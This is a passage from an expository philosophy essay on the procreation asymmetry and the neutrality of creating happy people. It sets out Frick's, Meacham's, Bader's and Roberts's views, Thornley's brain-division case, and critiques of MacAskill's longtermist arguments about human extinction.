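Frick anticipated the charge and concedes that starting from a one-sided requirement of this kind would beg the question. He says this is why the argument about people mattering has to come first. The wide-scope reason therefore shows how the two halves of the asymmetry can fit together, but the case for the neutral half rests on the earlier argument, which seems to apply to misery too.

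### Choosing between two happy children

Suppose a couple can have Ann, whose wellbeing would be 5, or Bob, whose wellbeing would be 8, or no child. Frick's Selection Requirement gives them a reason to have Bob rather than Ann if they are going to have a child. This reason is contrastive, meaning that it favours one option over another without being a reason to take either. It therefore does not favour having Bob over having no child.

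Frick's justification is that if we create someone, we have reason to want her life to go as well as possible in absolute terms, not merely as well as her own constitution allows. He again appeals to promises. If we could make one person a promise that we would keep only in part, or make another person a similar promise that we would keep in full, he thinks we have reason to make the second.

Aaron tests the idea on another of Frick's examples, in which an employer chooses between two workers who would cost the same but take home different wages after tax. In Aaron's version, two freelance designers would both receive adequate pay, one taking home $4,000 and the other $5,000. Each would buy the same computer, which costs $2,000 in the first designer's country and $3,000 in the second's, and other prices are the same for both. Neither choice does more good, and Aaron reports that people think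 it does not matter who gets the job. This suggests that we prefer the better-paid worker in the original case only because we expect the money to do more good. One could say that the larger wage is not more adequate, but then Frick's example no longer supports the principle.

### From reasons to betterness

Michael Tooley agrees with Frick that we have no reason to create happy people, but thinks that they make the world better. Frick thinks these two views are incompatible, because if one outcome is better than another, we must have at least some reason to choose it. He therefore explains betterness through reasons. On his account, one available outcome is better than another if and only if we would have overall reason to bring it about rather than the other, and it is better because we would have that reason. We have no reason to choose a happy child over no child, or the reverse, and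 making the child happier does not change this, so the two outcomes are incommensurate.

This is the unlimited version of neutrality, but it need not be greedy. Three of the worlds from Rabinowicz's presentation of Broome's argument show why:

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Frick discusses a case with the same structure, Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, and his reasoning applies here too. If only A and C are available, A is better, because Eve is worse off in C and Cain's happiness, which is no reason to create him, does not make up for her loss. If only B and C are available, C is better, as Broome and Rabinowicz also hold. If only A and B are available, neither is better, because Cain's life is worth living and is the best he could have.

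Broome objected that anyone who ranks A above C must also rank A above B. Frick answers that these verdicts belong to different choices. When all three worlds are available, A is better than B after all, because Cain now has a complaint in B that he could have been at 3. The ranking is then A, C, B, which is not circular.

Frick has to reject the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that how two outcomes compare does not depend on what else is available. He has to say that A is better than B if we could have chosen C, but not otherwise. Parfit thought that an option nobody takes could not make this kind of difference.

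Frick replies with an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless we throw Peter into its path, which would paralyse him. Many people think we should not throw him. But suppose we could also permissibly divert the trolley so that it killed Peter instead of the five, and would do so if we didn't throw him. Throwing him may then become permissible, because it is less bad for him than being hit. Adding a third option can therefore change how we should choose between the first two.

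The example makes it plausible that reasons depend on the available options. It makes the same claim about goodness plausible only if we accept Frick's account of "better". Broome allows that neutrality may be true of reasons but not of goodness, so he doesn't need to accept that account.

### Minimising harm

Other defenders of the asymmetry appeal to harm. The philosopher Melinda Roberts holds that a person's loss matters morally only in a world where that person exists. On this view, a miserable child's loss matters because she exists to suffer it, and the loss to a happy child whom nobody creates does not matter. But as Frick objects, this view cannot explain why the couple should have Bob rather than Ann, since Ann loses nothing by existing.

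Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* proposes a theory meant to solve the non-identity problem and the Mere Addition Paradox while avoiding the repugnant conclusion. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* classes it as a harm-minimising view. On such views, we should choose the outcome with the least harm, where the harm to a person is the amount by which her wellbeing falls short of what it could have been, and a person suffers no harm in an outcome where she does not exist.

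Meacham adds a counterpart relation, which matches people across outcomes. Thornley describes such relations as first matching each person with herself and then pairing off as many of the remaining people as possible. Ann and Bob never exist together, so each becomes the other's counterpart. Suppose the couple could also have Dan, whose wellbeing would be −5.

| Option | Child's wellbeing | Highest wellbeing of any counterpart | Harm |
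|---|---|---|---|
| No child | none | none | 0 |
| Ann | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Bob | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Dan | −5 | 8 | 13 |

The couple may have Bob or no child, but not Ann or Dan. If Ann were the only possible child, the harm in having her would be 0, so they could have her. If Dan were the only possible child, the harm in having him would still be 5, provided we count non-existence as 0 when measuring the harm to someone who exists. The theory thus implies both halves of the asymmetry and the usual verdict in non-identity cases.

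Meacham's view also agrees with Frick's about Adam, Eve and Cain. With all three worlds available, the harm is 0 in A, 1 in C (to Eve) and 2 in B (to Cain). If C is not available, the harm in B is 0, so Meacham's verdicts depend on which other options are available, as Frick's do.

The counterpart relation is hard to justify if what matters is harm to particular people. Thornley notes that views like this require us to create the happier child even though doing so is better for nobody. Ann could not have had a welfare level of 8, so her life counts as a harm only because someone else would have been happier. This objection is close to McMahan's complaint against Narveson's rule about choosing the happier child.

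In *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (2023), Aaron defends the asymmetry without counterparts. He holds that we have moral reasons to prevent what is bad for individuals but none to promote what is good for them, and he counts unfulfilled potential as bad. Someone who lives happily and dies at 30 misses more of what a human life can offer than someone who dies at 70, so we should create the second person rather than the first. The standard is human potential in general, so it does not matter that the first person could never have lived longer. But almost every happy life falls short of that standard in some way, so the theory seems to give us some reason not to create nearly any person we could.

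### Comparing only populations of equal size

The philosopher Ralf Bader's theory is about which worlds are better, rather than which acts cause least harm. As Thornley describes it, Bader's same-number utilitarianism ranks worlds with equally many people by their total wellbeing and treats worlds with different numbers of people as incommensurate. Bader shares Frick's worry that impersonal theories treat people as containers of value, and Aaron cites his work as a principled attempt to explain why an extra happy life adds nothing to the good of people in general. The restriction to equal numbers makes some sense on these terms, because it lets us pair each person in one world with a person in the other, while an extra person would have no counterpart.

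On this theory, the world with Bob is better than the world with Ann, and neither is better or worse than the world with no child. But the world with Dan is also not worse than the world with no child. Adding miserable people is therefore as neutral as adding happy ones, so our reason not to create Dan must come from something other than the value of the outcome.

The theory is also extremely greedy. It implies that a world of a million people in bliss is not better than a world of a million and one people in agony, because the populations differ in size. Frick had considered a related view, that comparisons between populations of different sizes are always imprecise. He rejected it because he found no clear justification for it and because of what it implied about lives not worth living.

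### People who divide

Thornley tests person-affecting views with a case adapted from Parfit. Surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have all her psychological features. Without the operation, Anna's wellbeing will be 80. With it, her wellbeing will be 70 before the division, and Lefty and Righty will have 100 each afterwards. Anyone applying a person-affecting theory to this case has to decide whether Lefty and Righty are additional people.

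If they are, Meacham's theory implies that the operation does Anna a harm of 10 and that leaving her alone does no harm, so it forbids the operation. Bader's theory implies that the two outcomes are incommensurate. Thornley thinks both verdicts conflict with the person-affecting idea, because the operation seems better for Anna. If only Lefty survived, Anna would have everything that matters in ordinary survival, with a long and happy life ahead. It is hard to see how Righty's survival could make this worse for her.

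One compromise is to give the wellbeing of Lefty and Righty half weight. Suppose the operation would leave Anna with 10 and each of them with 60. The weighted total is 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, so leaving Anna at 80 seems preferable. But an operation that left Anna with 10 and Lefty alone with 90 would be better for her than 80. Adding Righty at 10 should not make it worse, and changing their levels from 90 and 10 to 60 and 60 improves it. So the compromise also rules out an operation that is better for Anna.

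If Lefty and Righty are not additional people, their wellbeing counts in full, and the theory faces problems that person-affecting views were supposed to avoid. Suppose we could divide a person with a lifetime wellbeing of 100 into a thousand people with a lifetime wellbeing of 1 each. If we add up their wellbeing, the total is 1,000, so we ought to divide the person, which resembles the repugnant conclusion. The theory also implies that in other cases we ought to divide one happy person rather than relieve the suffering of another.

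A defender might accept these results and argue that division benefits the person who divides, whereas creating a stranger benefits no one who would otherwise exist. Thornley replies that we must also consider the people who result, each of whom has a poor life and is fully connected to someone who could have had a wonderful one. That makes the result unattractive, but the difference remains, and a person-affecting theorist may reasonably think it is what matters. Meacham could therefore give this defence if he counted the successors' wellbeing as Anna's. It is harder for Bader to give, because Anna, Lefty and Righty cannot all be the same person, and his theory does not allow us to compare one person with three.

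## MacAskill's argument and what neutrality implies about human extinction

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for the general public, the philosopher William MacAskill defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Part of his case for longtermism depends on rejecting the intuition of neutrality, which he argues against in the eighth chapter, "Is It Good to Make Happy People?" If humanity lasts a long time, most of the people who will ever live are still to come. If their existence would not make the world better, as the intuition implies, then their never existing is no reason to prevent human extinction.

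### The child with migraines

MacAskill's main argument concerns a woman with a vitamin deficiency, and Wolfendale (2022), in *practical reasoning*, sets out her options. She could have no child. She could conceive now and have a child who gets migraines. Or she could take supplements first and conceive later, in which case she would have a different child, without migraines. Both children would have good lives. The argument then goes as follows:

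1. The world with the migraine child is as good as the world with no child.
2. The world with the healthy child is as good as the world with no child.
3. If two worlds are each as good as a third, they are as good as each other.
4. So the world with the migraine child is as good as the world with the healthy child.

MacAskill thinks having the healthy child is obviously better, so he rejects the neutrality that led to steps 1 and 2. Hyde (2023), reviewing *What We Owe the Future*, points out that the argument relies on completeness and that MacAskill credits it to Broome's *Weighing Lives* in an endnote. Someone who accepts neutrality but rejects completeness can say that having either child is incommensurate with having none, which makes steps 1 and 2 false. The argument therefore refutes neutrality as equal goodness, which Rabinowicz had already given up, but not his own version.

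In one respect, MacAskill's case is easier to resist than Broome's. In Broome's case, Cain is the same person at both levels of wellbeing, so the higher level is better for him. In MacAskill's case, the children are different people, and waiting is better for neither of them. Someone who thinks that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody could therefore accept step 4, though few people would want to.

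Wolfendale objects that MacAskill overlooks conditional obligations, such as an obligation to avoid the migraines if you choose to have a child. Frick's Selection Requirement is a more developed version of the same idea. The objection is a good defence of normative neutrality, which allows the couple to remain childless but not to choose the migraine child over the healthy one. But it does not defend the claim MacAskill is attacking, which is that the outcomes are equally good.

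### MacAskill's other arguments

MacAskill also thinks that any argument that it is bad to create a life of suffering would be a good argument that it is good to create a flourishing one. Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, finds this much too strong. One could hold that suffering is bad but that the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who is deprived of it. Or one could hold that happiness is merely freedom from cravings and frustrations. The first view is closer to a statement of the asymmetry than an argument for it. The second is not much help to neutrality, since it implies that no life rises above zero, and so there are no happy lives in the relevant sense to be neutral about. MacAskill probably overstates his point, but the main arguments of Narveson and Frick both ran into the difficulty he describes.

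MacAskill next considers his nephews and nieces. When he imagines them staying happy through long and rewarding lives, it seems to him that the world is at least a little better because they exist. Vinding replies that these children already exist, so the intuition may be about the value of their continuing to live. Narveson could agree that it is good for existing children to stay happy.

MacAskill also cites the finding by Caviola and colleagues that people approve of adding a happy person about as much as they disapprove of adding an unhappy one. Hyde objects that something isn't good just because people think it is. Vinding mentions that, in the same research, participants on average wanted at least three happy people for every unhappy one before they thought a population better than none. In a pilot study of 172 people, the median participant wanted a hundred happy people for every unhappy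 one before pushing a button to create a new world. But someone who wants a hundred happy lives to make up for one miserable life still counts the happy lives in the world's favour, so these answers are evidence that people give extra weight to misery, not that they are neutral about happiness.

MacAskill also argues from how easily a different person might have existed in your place. The sperm that helped produce you had about a one in 200 million chance of doing so, and a slight change in timing would have led to somebody else. He compares us to "clumsy gods", because almost everything we do changes who will live later. A good climate policy will therefore lead to different, happier people in the distant future, rather than improve the lives of the people who would otherwise have lived then. Since the policy still seems to improve the future, MacAskill infers that adding people with happier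 lives is good.

The argument shows only that a world of happier people can be better than a world with the same number of less happy people. Bader's same-number utilitarianism implies this, yet it treats outcomes with different numbers of people as incommensurate. Wolfendale adds that we can have obligations to "those that come after us", whoever they turn out to be. The argument challenges the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, but it does not show that adding a person improves the world.

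### Where MacAskill ends up, and Plant's review

MacAskill favours the total view but is not certain of it, and he thinks we should give some weight to other theories. Citing work by Toby Ord and Hilary Greaves, he concludes that someone who is uncertain in this way should act on a critical-level view with a "low but positive critical level". This has the same form as Broome's theory, with the neutral level fixed a little above zero. MacAskill says this result takes into account theories that try to capture the intuition of neutrality. Vinding thinks that it leaves out asymmetric views and that giving them real weight could change the conclusion substantially.

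In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for *Utilitas*, Plant (2023) objects to how easily MacAskill reaches this position. MacAskill presents "future people count" as a simple premise because he thinks distance in time is like distance in space. Plant replies that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, whereas people in the far future are mostly hypothetical, because their existence depends on our choices. He doubts that we can benefit or harm someone who may never exist. He also doubts MacAskill's premise that we can make future people's lives go better, since in the long run we can only cause different people to exist, such as a happier Bob instead of Angela. He adds that MacAskill dismisses neutrality without first explaining why anyone believes it, and defends the total view in about four pages.

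The complaint about presentation is fair, because MacAskill's main argument does not apply to the incommensurate version. The point about hypothetical people needs qualifying. MacAskill borrows an example from Parfit in which a hiker drops broken glass that may cut a child many years later. The child may be hypothetical today, but if she comes to exist and steps on the glass, she will be hurt like anyone else. Neutrality does not excuse the hiker, because it concerns whether the child's happiness counts in favour of creating her, not how we should treat her once she exists.

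A longtermist can therefore accept neutrality and still care a great deal about the far future. MacAskill notes in the book that someone with the intuition might think it much more important to make the future good than to make it long. Limiting climate change and building stable institutions would still be worthwhile. Because these policies change who will exist, a believer in neutrality needs some way of comparing outcomes that contain different people, such as Frick's or Bader's, but does not need to think that more people are better. The same reasoning does not carry over to preventing extinction.

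### What is lost if humanity ends

In a 2022 review of MacAskill's book, the philosopher Kieran Setiya compares world peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and extinction. With eight billion people alive, the catastrophe kills 7.92 billion, and extinction kills only 80 million more. Many people would therefore see a larger difference between peace and the catastrophe than between the catastrophe and extinction. Longtermists disagree, because the survivors of the catastrophe could rebuild, and trillions of people might live after them. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains that on the total view, the deaths of everyone now alive would be a very small part of the loss from extinction. Setiya argues that if neutrality is right, the longtermist reasoning is mistaken, because the extra lives do not in themselves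 make the world better.

Rejecting neutrality is not enough to show that the longtermists are right about extinction. Broome is inclined to think that the absence of future generations would make the world worse, but he does not claim to know this, because he does not know where the neutral level lies. If most future lives fell below that level, their absence would make the world better.

Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, argues that neutrality is "no panacea" for people who dislike longtermism. She combines the total view for worlds of equal size with a neutral range that starts at zero and has no upper limit. A small example shows what this combination implies about extinction. In world X, ten existing people die early and nobody comes after them. In world Y, they live long lives and a thousand others follow.

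| World | Ten existing people | A thousand later people |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 each | do not exist |
| Y | 80 each | 50 each |
| Z | 10 each | 60 each |

Z is X with a thousand happy people added, so it is not better than X. But Z is better than Y, because the populations are the same size and Z has more total wellbeing (60,100 against 50,800). If Y were better than X, Z would be better than X too. So Y is not better than X, even though everyone in X is far better off in Y and all the later people have good lives. Setiya wanted to say that peace is much better than extinction and that extinction is not much worse than the death of 99 per cent. On this version of neutrality, peace is not better than extinction. Steele finds this the most disturbing consequence of the view.

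Harm to people alive now can be offset in the same way. Suppose the wellbeing of ten people falls from 80 to 10 each, while a thousand people come to exist at 3. Adding the thousand at 1 without harming anyone would have been neutral, with a total wellbeing of 1,800. The harmful change gives a total of 3,100, so it is better than the neutral change and cannot be worse than doing nothing. This is a problem for those who adopted neutrality to keep the interests of huge numbers of future people from outweighing those of people alive now.

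The result does depend on the numbers. If only a hundred people came to exist at 3, their combined wellbeing of 300 would not offset a loss of 700, and the change would be worse. Steele therefore thinks Broome was too quick to conclude that neutrality would cancel the badness of global warming. She suggests that opponents of longtermism should instead question its empirical assumptions, especially the claim that our ordinary choices affect so many future lives. (She has since written a chapter on the subject for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.)

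Another response to Setiya, *Puzzles for Everyone*, points out a starker implication of neutrality, that a utopia is no better than a lifeless rock. Narveson accepted something very similar in 1967. Someone who believes the limited version doesn't have to accept this, as long as life in the utopia is good enough to be above the neutral range.

### Does neutrality make extinction good?

Some philosophers have argued that the procreation asymmetry has an even worse consequence. Nils Holtug imagines that we could let humanity die out by having no children. If we have children instead, at least a few of the billions of people who follow will be miserable. On this view, their misery counts against creating them, but the happiness of the rest doesn't count in favor of creating anyone, so extinction seems better.

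Mogensen replies that Holtug assumes a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad overall. Believers in the asymmetry have reason to reject this, as Broome's argument about greediness showed. In Mogensen's example, Afryea has a welfare level of 5, and we could add Beom-seok and Csaba at 1 each, which would be neutral. We could also add Beom-seok at −1 and Csaba at 5. That seems better than adding them both at 1, because Csaba gains 4 while Beom-seok loses only 2. So Afryea's world without them is not better than the world with one miserable and one happy newcomer. If neutrality is true, then, a future with some bad lives need not be worse than extinction. By the same reasoning, it may not be better either, even if we have other reasons to want humanity to survive.

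### The deaths of existing people

The simplest reason to oppose extinction is that it would probably kill everyone alive. Meacham's theory can include this reason without becoming greedy. Suppose the only options are a disaster that kills everybody and a future in which people go on living well. The disaster harms its victims. Survival harms nobody, even though the later people might have been happier in some other future, because that future is not available.

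However, this is an objection to killing, and humanity could go extinct without anyone being killed. Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that makes everyone as well off as possible but leaves them infertile. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) gives a version in which existing people have a wellbeing of 10 if they all take the pill. If many of them refuse, existing people have a wellbeing of 8, but a great many future people will live at 10. On Meacham's theory, refusing the pill harms each existing person by 2 and taking it harms nobody, so everyone should take it. Roberts warns that the case is hard to imagine properly, since many people want children and would hate to belong to the last generation, but their sadness makes extinction bad only for them.

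Another case used against person-affecting views compares two pandemics. A lingering pandemic kills seven billion of the eight billion people now alive, and then ten million people a year for 10,000 years. A sudden one kills all eight billion. The lingering pandemic causes 107 billion deaths and the sudden one only 8 billion, yet the sudden one seems worse because it ends humanity. A view on which every early death is bad and no happy life is good implies that extinction is the better outcome. Aaron's theory seems to imply this, since it counts unfulfilled potential as bad and gives us no reason to promote what is good.

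Other person-affecting views do better. If these are the only two options and the later victims' lives are worth living, Meacham's theory favours the lingering pandemic. Seven billion people die either way, a billion are better off if the pandemic lingers, and none of the later victims could have lived longer, because otherwise they would never have existed. The case is therefore a serious objection only to views that count the bad in future lives and ignore the good.

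Some person-affecting arguments leave out future people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers whether to build AI far more capable than humans, counting only the interests of people alive today. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years if it stops ageing. Building it now raises their life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent, since a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. The obvious objection is that this gives no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent. If there could be enough of them, even a small weight might reverse the answer. Bostrom sets that question aside and says that other factors would matter to an overall verdict.

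### The value of humanity

Frick offers a reason to preserve humanity that does not depend on how much wellbeing future people would have. As Mogensen reports, Frick argued in 2017 that humanity is valuable for its own sake, because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. If we value something in this way, we want it to continue to exist, but we don't necessarily want more of it. This would explain why many people hope humanity will last a long time without wanting the population at any given time to be as large as possible. Frick's view also counts against taking Glover's pill, although the pill kills nobody.

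One of Mogensen's two main objections is that greediness may cancel this value along with everything else, because survival would add many people whose lives are neutral. Frick's later work contains a possible reply. If which outcome is better depends on the options we have, survival could be better than extinction when we must choose between them. But Mogensen points out that outcomes can also come about without anyone choosing them. It would be strange if one outcome were worse than another when we had to choose between them, but no worse when neither was chosen.

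Mogensen also questions whether humanity deserves to be valued in this way. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. People who want to conserve valuable things may also care about other species, which humans are driving to extinction at a rate comparable to the great mass extinctions of the past. These points raise doubts but don't refute the view, since something can have terrible faults and still be worth preserving. Mogensen concluded that we should remain committed to humanity's survival, in an interview recorded in December 2025 and written up by Qureshi and Wiblin.

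The worry about greediness is about which outcome is better overall. Frick could instead say that the value of humanity gives us a reason to preserve it, whether or not survival makes the world better. This claim would fit the normative version of neutrality, but it would not show that extinction would be a bad outcome.

### Roberts's reply to McMahan

McMahan thinks that human extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes, partly because of the loss to people who would never exist. Roberts accepts that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it. But she argues that it does not follow that all their losses matter, and she holds that a loss counts only in a world where the person who suffers it exists. McMahan argues that happy and miserable children should be treated alike, and Roberts replies that assuming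 this begs the question.

Her position, which she calls restricted neutrality, is that other things equal, adding happy people leaves the world exactly as good as before, provided that no available outcome is better for any of them. If Cain could exist at 3, then the world with him at 1 is worse than the world without him, so Broome's contradiction does not arise. The restriction does not help with the child with migraines, because waiting would not be better for that child. As stated, restricted neutrality still implies that having either child is exactly as good as having none, so MacAskill's argument still works.

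McMahan's other challenge is whether to populate a distant planet where very many people would have good lives and a much smaller number would have bad ones. If the happy lives count for nothing, it seems that the bad lives must decide the matter and that we must leave the planet empty. Roberts denies this because the choice offers each possible person a high chance of a good life and a low chance of a bad one. She compares it to a risky decision on behalf of your own child, whose wellbeing will be zero if you do nothing. You may take the risk if it will probably make her life much better, even though it could make it much worse.

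On Roberts's view, then, the prospect of happiness can justify exposing someone to a risk of misery, though it cannot require us to create her. But Roberts also accepts that the world in which we populate the planet is worse than the world in which we do not, because some of the people turn out to be miserable. By the same reasoning, if even a few future people have bad lives, humanity's survival should be the worse outcome on her view, other things equal, although we may still choose it.

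McMahan acknowledges a difficulty with his own position, in a passage Roberts quotes. If the reason to create a well-off person is weak, our reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many of us believe, and so is our reason to create a happier child rather than a less happy one. If it is strong, we have a duty to have children far more often than most people will accept.
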